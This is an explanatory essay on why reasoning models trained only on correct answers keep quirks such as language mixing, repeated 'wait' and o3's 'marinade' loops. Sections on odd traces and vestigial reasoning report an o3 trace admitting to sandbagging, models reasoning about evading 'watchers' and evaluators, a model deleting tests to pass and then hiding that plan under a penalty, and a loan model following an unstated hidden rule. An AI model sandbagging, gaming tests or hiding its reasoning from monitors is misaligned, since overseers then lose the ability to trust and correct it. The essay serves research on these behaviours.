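# Why Reasoning Models Trained Only on Correct Answers Keep Odd Habits in Their Reasoning

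## How outcome-only training treats text it does not grade

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known early examples. Much of this working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, resembles a careful student's notes on scrap paper. But some traces switch from English to Chinese and back in the middle of an argument, some heavily overuse a few stock words, and some become so odd that a reader can barely follow them.

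DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025, only for correct answers and a simple layout. It did not ask for the model's odd reasoning habits, so it is unclear where they came from and why training did not remove them. Some researchers think they are left over from earlier training. Others think they help the model reason, or trace them to human text and other stages of training. Each explanation has to fit the same training procedure, which follows a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

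### From base model to reasoning model

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The first and largest stage of training teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text, and researchers call the result a base model. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that these came from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. A base model can already write something that looks like a solution to a maths problem, because its training text contained many solutions, but it does not reliably write correct ones.

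Developers usually go on to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts that people wrote or chose. Only afterwards do they turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task and a score decides which attempts to strengthen. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI left out the imitation stage, on the hypothesis that human ways of reasoning might narrow what the model would explore. This makes R1-Zero an unusually clean case, since nobody held up a specimen of good reasoning for it to copy. (The later R1 had human-edited examples to imitate, and also a language-consistency reward for keeping its trace in one language.)

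R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two rule-based rewards, weighted equally, for accuracy and format. The accuracy rule gave a final maths answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not. A multiple-choice answer had to pick the right option, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of marker tags. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use a neural network as a grader because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during long training. The prompt asked for a reasoning process and then an answer, and DeepSeek-AI left out advice on how to reason. No program or person scored the content of the reasoning.

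Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the final answer and, at most, its layout. The main alternative is process supervision, where a second model also scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek researchers tried this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. An attempt is one reasoning trace and its final answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

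### One score for every token

A score for a whole attempt has to become a change in the model somehow. R1-Zero used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the model writes its 16 attempts, which differ because the program draws tokens at random. DeepSeek-AI sampled at a "temperature" of 1, meaning that the program drew tokens at exactly the probabilities the model assigned, with no sharpening towards the likeliest. The rules score the 16 attempts. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt:

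advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Because the average is subtracted, an attempt gains credit only if it scores above the average for attempts at the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, puts every question on a similar scale. The format reward soon stops having an effect, because once all 16 attempts keep to the layout, it raises every score and the average by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it.

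The training program next adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, by applying the attempt's advantage to every token in the attempt. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for long tasks, explains that a positive advantage makes each token more likely in the context where it appeared, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage leaves it alone. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) use the general theory of reinforcement learning to derive why every token gets the same advantage. If the only reward comes at the end, the total reward still to come is the same from every position in the attempt, so the first token, the decisive step and the filler around it all receive the same credit.

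Researchers mostly regard giving every token equal credit as a defect. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of the method and its descendants, argues that equal credit wastes effort on uninformative tokens and dilutes the signal at decisive ones. It lists several variants that score segments or single tokens separately. The defect is convenient for studying quirks because it makes the treatment of ungraded text easy to calculate.

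Suppose that 8 of the 16 attempts at some question are right. Leave the format reward aside, so that a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is one half. So is the standard deviation, if one divides by the group size of 16, as the formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does. A right attempt therefore gets (1 − ½) ÷ ½ = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. Now take a Chinese phrase that turns up in 4 of the right attempts and 4 of the wrong ones. It collects four pushes up and four pushes down, for a net push of 0. If the same phrase turns up in 6 right attempts and 2 wrong ones, the net push is +4, and the phrase becomes more likely. At no point does the training program look for Chinese. (The real update also averages over the attempts, and *DeepSeekMath* divides each attempt's push by its length, so that a token in a long attempt moves less. Neither changes the idea.)

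Whether training reinforces a phrase depends on how the attempts containing it compare with the rest of the group. Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts are right. Under a right-or-wrong reward, each right attempt has an advantage of √(number wrong ÷ number right), or about +0.58, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −√(number right ÷ number wrong), or about −1.73. If a phrase appears in 6 right attempts and 2 wrong ones, the advantages of those attempts add up to 6 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, which is 0. The phrase gets no net reinforcement because three quarters of the attempts containing it succeed, the same share as in the whole group.

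GRPO's advantages are more extreme when a group is unevenly split between right and wrong attempts. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that a single right attempt among 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. Every token in that attempt is reinforced nearly four times as strongly as a token in a right attempt from an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same side effect of dividing by a small standard deviation. The lone right attempt need not have come from good reasoning. On a question with four options, 16 blind guesses produce 4 right answers on average, and GRPO rewards a lucky guess exactly as it rewards a sound derivation. DeepSeek-AI's list of reinforcement-learning data includes 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so its training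 could have rewarded lucky guesses.

How much harm this does is less clear. Wang and colleagues changed the advantage so that its size for a correct attempt does not depend on how many other attempts succeeded. A very small model's average score on eight maths benchmarks rose from 34.2% to 36.6%, and the gains were clearer on tests with a limited set of possible answers. DAPO, an existing GRPO variant, reached 36.3%, so the effect looks real but modest.

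### When the push averages to zero

The worked example gives a tally for one group, while the general result concerns the average over many groups. In a given context (the question plus everything the model has written so far), if the chance of a right answer is the same whichever token the model chooses next, the expected push on that choice is zero.

The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Write p(a) for the probability of token a. Reinforcement learning of this kind pushes on the logarithm of p(a), in proportion to the advantage, each time the model draws a. If the average advantage is some constant c whatever the token, the expected push is

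c × Σ p(a) ∇log p(a) = c × Σ ∇p(a) = c × ∇1 = 0

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's weights and Σ adds up over all tokens. Frequent tokens receive more pushes, rare ones receive fewer, and raising them all in this proportion changes nothing, since they compete for the same total. Mishra and colleagues use this identity for a standard purpose, to show that subtracting an average from the reward does not bias training. The same line of algebra covers ungraded text. It does not even need c to be zero.

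Outcome-only training neither favors nor removes text that doesn't affect the answer, so on average such text stays as common as it was in the base model. For instance, R1-Zero, which mixes English and Chinese, started from a base model trained mostly on text in those two languages.

The push in any one group can be far from the average. Suppose that in the earlier group with 8 right attempts, 8 of the 16 attempts contain a phrase that has no bearing on the answer. The phrase appears in exactly four right and four wrong attempts in only about 38% of such groups. In roughly one group in fifteen, at least 6 of the 8 attempts with the phrase are right, which gives the phrase a push of +4 or more. A push of −4 or less is equally likely. If all 32 questions in a training step looked like this, about two of them would strongly encourage the phrase by chance and about two would strongly discourage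 it. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) formalises this by splitting the push on a token into the token's own contribution to the outcome and the contributions of all the other tokens in the attempt. In a long trace the second part varies far more than the first, so the signal for a token with little influence on the answer comes almost entirely from the other tokens. Over thousands of steps these chance pushes largely cancel, but they may not cancel completely, so the frequency of a harmless phrase can drift.

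The algebra also simplifies by treating each context as separate. A real model almost never sees exactly the same context twice, and it stores everything in shared weights. An update that makes a phrase more or less likely in one trace therefore also affects similar places in other traces, so text that has no effect on the answer in one context can become more or less likely because of updates from similar contexts.

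Most versions of GRPO also clip the credit a token can earn by becoming more likely than it was when the model wrote the attempts. The clip limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so with a typical clip of 0.2, a token at 50% gets credit for a rise of at most 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% gets credit for at most 0.2. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the accuracy reward with a coin flip, so that none of the text affected the score. The expected advantage is then exactly zero, and a standard first-order estimate predicts no change in the variety of the model's output. In their experiments, however, clipping made the output more deterministic. The estimate misses this effect because it leaves out the clip and the smaller higher-order terms.

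If that carries over to R1-Zero, training would exaggerate the model's existing preferences in ungraded text, making common phrasings more common and rare ones rarer. This is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues' theory assumes a clip below 1, while DeepSeek-AI set the clip to 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of the later R1, which caps the ratio at elevenfold. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a low clip value cut off the signal for many tokens and hurt performance.

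### The pull towards a reference model

One part of R1-Zero's training does act on every token, whether or not the final answer is correct. GRPO adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version. If the reference model is the base model, the penalty steadily pushes a phrase that noise has made more common back toward its original frequency, even though the reward does not depend on the phrase.

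For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI used only a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps, about 25 times during the run. It explained that the model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room to explore against stability.

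Suppose the base model writes a certain Chinese phrase in 2% of the places where it would fit, and random changes during training raise this to 3% by step 400. Until then, the penalty pulls the rate weakly towards 2%. When the current model replaces the reference model at step 400, the penalty starts pulling towards 3%. The penalty therefore slows change but does not permanently reverse it. It can't explain why a quirk stayed at exactly the base model's rate, and a quirk that grew despite the penalty did not necessarily help the model reach correct answers.

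### Absent from the reward is not the same as without effect on it

The zero result applies only to text that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Training can still change features that the reward formula omits if they affect correctness. R1-Zero's reward had no term for the length of the trace, yet the average length rose steadily through training. Both length and accuracy jumped around step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI raised the limit on an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Longer traces gave the model room to check its steps and try alternatives. Attempts that did so were right more often, so they tended to get a higher advantage, and training reinforced them.

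Text that the reward formula omits falls into four cases, and the training rule makes a different prediction for each. Inert text doesn't affect whether the answer is right and appears as often in right attempts as in wrong ones. Accompanying text doesn't affect correctness either, but it appears more often in right attempts. Helpful text makes a right answer more likely, and harmful text makes it less likely.

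| Ungraded text | Expected push on the choice to write it | Frequency during training | Accuracy if the text disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Zero | Stays near the base model's rate, with some drift | No change |
| Accompanying | Zero | Rises with whatever it accompanies | No change, unless something useful disappears with it |
| Helpful | Positive | Rises | Falls |
| Harmful | Negative | Falls | Rises |

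The row for accompanying text seems to conflict with the worked example, where a phrase that appeared in 6 right attempts and 2 wrong ones got a push of +4. Suppose again that 8 of 16 attempts are right, and that half of the 16 use a substitution that usually works. At one point in the substitution, the model writes a connecting phrase, in Chinese in some attempts and in English in others, and the language has no effect on what follows.

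| Attempts | Right | Wrong | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, Chinese phrase | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Substitution, English phrase | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Other methods | 2 | 6 | −4 |

The Chinese phrase and the English phrase that competes with it for the same spot both get +2, so training does not change how the model chooses between them. The model's earlier choice of the substitution over other methods gets +4 and becomes more common. Because the Chinese phrase comes with that method, Chinese becomes more frequent across whole traces, even though the model is no more likely to choose it over English. Researchers who report only the total can easily mistake this side effect for a direct effect of the reward on language choice.

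In a real network, useful steps and the text around them are less cleanly separated, because they share weights and credit for one can affect the other. Mishra and colleagues suggest that equal credit favours learning successful sequences as whole templates. This is an interpretation that their experiments do not test, since they measured only the structure of GRPO's updates on a small model. If they are right, accompanying text would become somewhat more likely even at the point of choice. It would also be harder to remove without side effects, because a penalty on the Chinese phrase might also discourage the substitution, and accuracy would then fall even though the phrase itself does not help produce the answer.

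Even when text helps or harms the answer, the rule can only act on differences between attempts. The 16 advantages always add up to zero, so if every attempt at a question contains the same harmful habit, the pushes on it cancel, however many answers it spoils. The habit can shrink only if the model sometimes happens to leave it out and does better when it does. Likewise, training can't reinforce a useful habit that the model never tries. Groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail produce no push at all, so training on easy problems doesn't discourage a habit that merely makes them longer to solve. R1-Zero's reward did not penalize length, so padding lowered the reward only if it led to a wrong answer or made the attempt hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

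Counting how often a quirk appears before and after outcome-only training shows whether it became more common, but not whether it helps the model reach correct answers or merely appears alongside them. Testing whether it helps requires removing the quirk, preferably without disturbing the reasoning around it, and checking whether the answers get worse.

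## What the odd reasoning traces look like

A Chinese word in an English sentence is easy to spot, but even a careful reader can miss a familiar English word used with a new meaning. How much of the reasoning outsiders can read also depends on the model. DeepSeek released the weights of its models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them and read every trace in full. For OpenAI's models, outsiders rely on excerpts and a few statistics that OpenAI and the groups it works with have published.

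### Two languages in one trace

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, and lists this habit, along with poor readability, among the reasons for building R1. It explains the mixing only briefly, saying that the base model learned from several languages, especially English and Chinese, and gives no rate of mixing for R1-Zero or the base model. The base model's training explains why the second language is Chinese rather than some other language. It is less clear why the model would switch in the middle of an argument, since most English and Chinese documents stay in one language throughout.

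DeepSeek-AI also reports that it often saw language mixing while training R1, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. R1-Zero's fixed instructions were in English, so with a question in Chinese, the model would have read both languages before it wrote anything. When DeepSeek-AI used R1-Zero's traces to make examples for R1, it filtered out mixed-language ones and told another model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

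The mixing can be as small as one word. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, sometimes writes 至少 ("at least") in otherwise English working, where the English phrase would mean the same thing. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a similar pattern in GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. Apollo measured the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Cyrillic. OpenAI published the figures in February 2026 in the model's system card, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release.

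| Model | Non-Latin share of reasoning tokens | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version labelled "Robin Alpha") | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

GPT-5.3-Codex produces non-Latin tokens at about 34 times GPT-5's rate. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that would mean about 55 on average, against one or two for GPT-5. These tokens are probably spread quite unevenly across traces. Apollo reports that the foreign words often make sense as substitutes for English ones, but are more frequent when the reasoning has degraded into repetitive loops, so a few bad traces could supply a large part of the total.

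The measure misses French and Spanish words, because those languages use the Latin alphabet. It may also count Greek letters in formulas; OpenAI's short account does not explain how Apollo treated them. These flaws affect all three models, though, so they are very unlikely to explain a gap this wide unless the test questions also differed. A more serious limit is that Apollo compared finished models. OpenAI does not publish its training recipes in as much detail as DeepSeek did, so nobody outside the company can tell which change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex raised the rate.

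### "Wait"

R1-Zero's best-known odd habit is writing the word "wait". DeepSeek-AI prints part of a trace in which an intermediate version of the model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. DeepSeek-AI presents this as a model learning to rethink. But it's unclear from the excerpt whether the pause helped, because the steps after it repeat the earlier ones and the excerpt ends before any answer.

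DeepSeek-AI also counted the word "wait" throughout training. It was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI also asked three experts for words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into a list of ten. The list includes "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as the more general words "but" and "however". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training.

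Both counts are hard to interpret because traces jumped in length when DeepSeek-AI raised the token limit at step 8,200. Longer traces contain more of every word, and DeepSeek-AI does not make clear whether it adjusted the counts for length. Length might explain much of the rise in "but" and "however", which occur in any long argument. It explains the spike in "wait" less well, because the word was almost absent before, and doubling the length of the traces would add very few uses. The higher limit could still have contributed indirectly to the spike by giving the model room for second attempts, which "wait" can introduce.

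Frequent use of "wait" is not necessarily a tic, because the word often begins a useful check. One of the maths traces that DeepSeek-AI used as training examples for R1 contains both a useful "wait" and an empty one. The model derives the formula √(n⁴ + 289), writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", and goes back through its steps one by one. A few lines later it writes "Wait" again, but only adds that 17² is 289, which it had already worked out. A word count doesn't distinguish these uses, so the rise in "wait" combines useful checking and empty habit in unknown proportions.

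### "Marinade", "illusions" and rows of dots

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, habitually repeats words that are much harder to defend as useful. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints a passage in which o3 was working out whether anyone would check its work. The passage includes the line "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and goes on to repeat "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. 1a3orn finds it hard to see how text like this could contribute to the model's reasoning.

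The excerpt comes from a September 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They also measured how unusual the words are by dividing each word's frequency in the traces by its frequency in a 2017 dataset of general web text. For "marinade", the ratio was 8,344 on difficult science questions and 6,943 on alignment tests, which are scenarios designed to find out whether a model will deceive or disobey.

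How often a word with a ratio this large appears in the traces depends on how rare it is in web text. If it makes up one in a million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 means about one word in 120 in the traces. If it makes up one in ten million, the same ratio means one word in 1,200. A high ratio also doesn't prove that a word is out of place, since any physics term would be overrepresented in answers to physics questions. The subject matter might partly explain "disclaim" in scenarios about rules and honesty. It doesn't explain "marinade," whose ratio was higher on the science questions than on the alignment tests, so the habit isn't limited to artificial scenarios about deception. Comparing traces with web text also doesn't show when the habit arose. To find that out, one would need to compare o3 with its own base model.

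Odd vocabulary also appears in the reasoning of models released after o3. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, had access to the raw traces of GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) quotes a trace in which the model is deciding whether to reuse existing solutions to a set of programming problems. The trace includes the words "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". (Crates are packages of ready-made code in the programming language Rust.) METR explains only that the model is considering a potentially invalid solution. A "code illusion" is perhaps code that looks as if it works but doesn't, though programmers don't use the phrase.

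GPT-5 also produced rows of dots, some of which METR shortened in its GPT-5 report to save space. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, guessed that the model was getting distracted. A commenter under 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every block contained exactly 16 dots and concluded that the dots did not count anything, unless the counting happened in the parts METR had cut. Language models' vocabularies often store long runs of punctuation as single tokens, which may explain the number. If 16 dots are one token in GPT-5's vocabulary, the model produced each block in a single step, and a page of dots is the same token repeated, much like a page of "illusions".

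### Ordinary words with new meanings

Comparing word frequencies works well for a word as out of place as "marinade" but badly for a common word that changes its sense. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, describes how o3 reasoned about being graded or watched. In traces from before any safety training, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking or scoring its work from outside the scenario. As training went on, it used these words more, and more often to refer to an outside checker. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

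This is semantic drift, a gradual change in what a model uses a word to mean. 1a3orn gives a mild example: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." 1a3orn treats this use of "watchers" as a possible midpoint toward a private language, while one commenter thought the ordinary meaning, "someone who may be reading", was enough to explain it. The commenter seems right about this sentence, since a reader who has never seen the usage understands it at once. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are harder to notice, because their ordinary meanings also fit a software task. Someone searching traces for signs that a model suspects a test would look for "test" and "grader" and could easily miss "aggregator".

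Proper names can drift in meaning too. While evaluating GPT-5, METR found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are less sure that this was a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, much as some people call every vacuum cleaner a Hoover. In the five alignment tests that OpenAI's post examines, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", at up to about 0.35 uses per 1,000 reasoning tokens. It also appeared alongside invented-sounding projects about mine safety, mostly when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that may never have existed.

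### From clipped notes to word salad

Traces also differ in how far they depart from ordinary sentences. In the mildest cases, the model drops small words, as people do in notes to themselves. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a scenario where an executive called Kyle is about to delete the AI and then gets trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the AI can cancel the emergency services. The model did not cancel them in any of the ten runs, but in one it wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops. But immediate human safety priority?" This is easy to expand into "If Kyle is incapacitated, perhaps the deletion will stop, but isn't human safety the immediate priority?" Clipped prose like this takes some effort to read but loses little meaning. The trace about reusing Rust solutions is just as terse, but its arithmetic is correct, with 76 of 117 problems given as 65%.

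The o3 excerpts in OpenAI's post are harder to read because the grammar breaks down. The model writes that using code "is parted of conversation" and that its overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation". Elsewhere it writes "Myself want to pass". "Vantage" and "parted" also fill the worst passages of o3's reasoning, but here each appears on its own in a sentence that can still be understood. The model is considering whether anyone will notice that it used code after being told not to. The longest loops come from the finished o3, after safety training, while the excerpts in the post come from an earlier stage, so the two sets need separate explanations.

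The most extreme traces contain passages with no argument a reader can follow. In one test, o3 had to report whether it had sandbagged, meaning underperformed on purpose. Its trace begins readably, and o3 writes that it intentionally underperformed. It then repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each before writing "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back." The trace then becomes readable again, and o3 reasons that since it withheld its ability on purpose, it is obviously sandbagging.

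The model recovered from the loop with the same conclusion it had before, which suggests that the loop contributed nothing. We can't tell from the excerpt, because the researchers shortened it in several places and no one knows what the model would have written without the loop. 1a3orn suggests that the passage may show a model clearing its head, with the filler pushing a stale line of thought far enough back for a new one to start.

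Despite the loop, the model also returned to the question. R1-Zero's messy reasoning can barely be compared with tidy final prose, because the text after its trace gave only the answer. To get a readable solution, DeepSeek-AI had to have another model write one from the trace.

Some of the disorder depends on the sampling settings. DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1 because higher temperatures at that stage led to incoherent output. In a long trace, one unlikely token becomes part of the context for everything after it. But when DeepSeek-AI tested models with long outputs by always choosing the most likely token, it saw more repetition. The same model can look incoherent at one setting and repetitive at another, so comparisons between models mean little unless the settings match.

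### What outsiders can see

OpenAI does not show users the raw traces of its reasoning models. METR needed a special connection to read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, and its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the report. Google once showed the reasoning of its Gemini models but later replaced it with summaries. Some readers suspect that Anthropic shows an edited version of its Claude models' reasoning. Summaries are no use for studying quirks because rewriting a trace for readability removes them.

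METR's staff understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential information, and they report changing no conclusions or tone because of it. They acknowledge that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public access. Sato, who worked on the GPT-5 evaluation, confirmed in an online discussion that the redactions in METR's earlier report on that model included some longer extracts from reasoning traces. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. But those conclusions concerned dangerous capabilities, and the redacted extracts could still matter a great deal to someone studying how the model writes.

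Researchers choose excerpts because they are striking, which makes the traces look odder than they usually are, while a company that withholds passages might make them look more normal. Schoen and colleagues countered the bias toward striking excerpts by setting randomly chosen examples beside most of their hand-picked ones, and their word ratios don't depend on excerpts at all. Those ratios make it very hard to argue that "marinade" is a rarity that someone found in thousands of clean traces. They are much less informative about how common loops are, because one trace that repeats a word a hundred times raises the average as much as a hundred traces that use it once.

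The evidence on newer OpenAI models is thin and mixed. METR read 81 transcripts from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 30 from scenarios like Kyle's, 20 from tests of strategic subversion and 31 from AI research tasks. It found several instances of non-standard language and judged the reasoning similar in character to GPT-5's overall, with limited evidence that the odd language was less frequent. Because the sample was so small, it drew no confident conclusion. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's stock words, but two traces could easily lack them by chance. GPT-5.3-Codex then showed the sharp rise in non-Latin script. A model can evidently improve on one quirk and get worse on another, so "stranger" and "cleaner" are poor labels for a whole trace. OpenAI has released newer models since, and the figure for February 2026 may not hold for them.

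It is also unclear how far the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In the discussion under 1a3orn's post, a researcher who was finishing a paper on illegible reasoning reported that R1 and xAI's Grok 4 also write strange traces, and that Alibaba's QwQ does so to a lesser extent. As far as he knew, only Anthropic's models did not. Others who have read many traces disagree, finding R1 and QwQ close to ordinary English most of the time and considering o3 the outlier. Because R1 and QwQ are open, anyone can check these claims by running them on the same questions, and researchers have since had other models score large numbers of traces for readability. Clean traces from a closed model are harder to interpret because, unless the developer discloses whether it trained the reasoning to be readable, a reader cannot tell if the quirks never appeared or if the developer removed them.

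## The view that the quirks are leftovers

Many people who read traces like o3's "illusions illusions marinade" conclude that the words do nothing. On this view, a quirk survived training because it appeared in the same attempts as something useful or because nothing in the reward discouraged it. In one version of the idea, the text happened to come after good reasoning. In another, it used to be reasoning, and in a third, the wording drifted.

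### A stumble after a good step

1a3orn calls such text a "spandrel". In architecture a spandrel is the leftover space beside an arch, and biologists borrowed the word for features that evolution produced only as by-products of others. 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins several important games, notices she wore the same red socks each time, and wears them to every big game after that. The socks probably do nothing, but they are harmless and she can't be sure what caused the wins. Unlike the training program, she can at least ask herself how socks could matter.

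On a long, hard question, a language model might take a good step, accidentally write the same word several times, then recover and reach the right answer. Training would reinforce every token in the attempt, including the repeated words. The next time the model reasoned in a similar way, it would be slightly more likely to repeat itself at the same point, and another right answer would strengthen the habit.

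This explanation is incomplete, as the earlier substitution example showed. Attempts that take the same good step without stumbling earn the same credit, so a leftover habit can grow only when their effect on training doesn't cancel the effect of the attempts that stumble. This can happen when only one attempt at a hard question succeeds and that attempt includes a stumble, because no clean attempt offsets it. It can also happen when reinforcing the good step makes the words after it more likely too, since the same weights produce both.

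Meta's researchers saw something similar while training a model to write code. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later when some gibberish attempts succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially on software-repair tasks, where a single attempt can run to 128 rounds of commands and 131,000 tokens but gets only one score. Meta had also dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so no penalty kept the wording close to that model's. The gibberish stopped increasing after Meta began discarding any attempt that contained a token that was both rare and, by the model's own estimate, less likely than about one in a million.

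The early decline in gibberish shows that it does some harm, at least at first. It could increase later only if chance outweighed the harm or the harm shrank, perhaps because the model learned to continue reasoning after the nonsense.

### Reasoning the model no longer needs

Caleb Biddulph once expected reinforcement learning to make reasoning traces efficient, with every token contributing to the answer. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) he argues that it works more like evolution, which leaves organs in place after they lose their function. For example, writing out a certain argument might help a model early in training, before it learns to reach the same answer internally in a single step. After that, attempts with and without the argument succeed equally often, so training doesn't push the model to drop it. Once almost every attempt is right, training stops changing how often the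 argument appears. Biddulph thinks some of this text never helped at all and only happened to appear alongside right answers.

His test used a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) had trained for *Do models say what they learn?* They gave invented loan applications to a chat model with 7 billion weights and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The prompt did not mention nationality and asked for careful analysis of whether the applicant would repay. After training, the model followed the hidden rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, yet nationality never appeared as a reason in its traces. Half the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would have scored about 50%.

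At Biddulph's request, Arditi then forced the model to give its recommendation immediately, with no reasoning. Accuracy fell to 73.6% under the original prompt, which still included an instruction to write an analysis, and to 81.3% under a prompt changed to request only a recommendation. Biddulph attributes the remaining loss to an unfamiliar context, because the model had always written an analysis first during training. The gap between the two prompts gives his explanation some support, since neither run contained any reasoning and matching the request to the reply recovered 7.7 of the 25.9 points lost.

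An earlier test complicates his interpretation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the trace never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old trace word for word and had the model recommend again. If the model had been taking nationality straight from the application, every recommendation would have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. The tone of the traces conveyed the decision. For one Canadian, the model treated a shortfall of $1,090 a year as a minor concern, but for an otherwise identical American it described the same shortfall as financial strain.

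So the model could mostly manage without the trace, but when the trace was there, the recommendation usually followed it. Biddulph allows for this possibility and regards it as internal reasoning "with extra steps". That is a fair description if the question is whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones, but the trace still affected the recommendation.

The loan traces do contain some text that is closer to inert. Before training, 42.8% of them mentioned nationality, typically while summarising the application, and afterwards 43.9% did. Arditi and colleagues also trained models on other hidden rules, such as ones involving age or income. After training, models tended to cite the relevant attribute more if citing it had been associated with right answers before training, and less if it had been associated with wrong ones. These shifts were small, but they fit Biddulph's claim that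 training reinforces whatever accompanies success.

Biddulph's clearest example of text that remains after it stops being useful comes from an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI penalized the model for revealing this plan in its trace, it wrote a long attempt at solving the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph guesses that the model originally deleted tests after real attempts had failed, and that the penalty removed the admission but left the attempt before it. But a reward that depends on the trace no longer depends only on the outcome, and a commenter on his post objected that his examples all involved either such rewards or unfamiliar situations. The commenter also expected a penalty on length to remove most useless text. Biddulph agreed, but advised against one because it would encourage the model to hide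 more reasoning in fewer tokens.

### Wording that nothing holds in place

Drift can produce quirks that never accompanied a good step or had a function. 1a3orn gives the example of people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language would change without becoming any better suited to the island. In the discussion under 1a3orn's later essay, *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), Biddulph attributes o3's vocabulary to drift. He doubts that repeating a word several times in a row is more efficient than English, and thinks o3's style slowly changed because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

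1a3orn is sceptical of the drift explanation, partly because models first learn from a fixed body of human text, and partly because good training should discourage a style that is less efficient than English. The typology adds that if drift were the whole explanation, penalizing strange language would not reduce accuracy, but it seems to reduce it somewhat.

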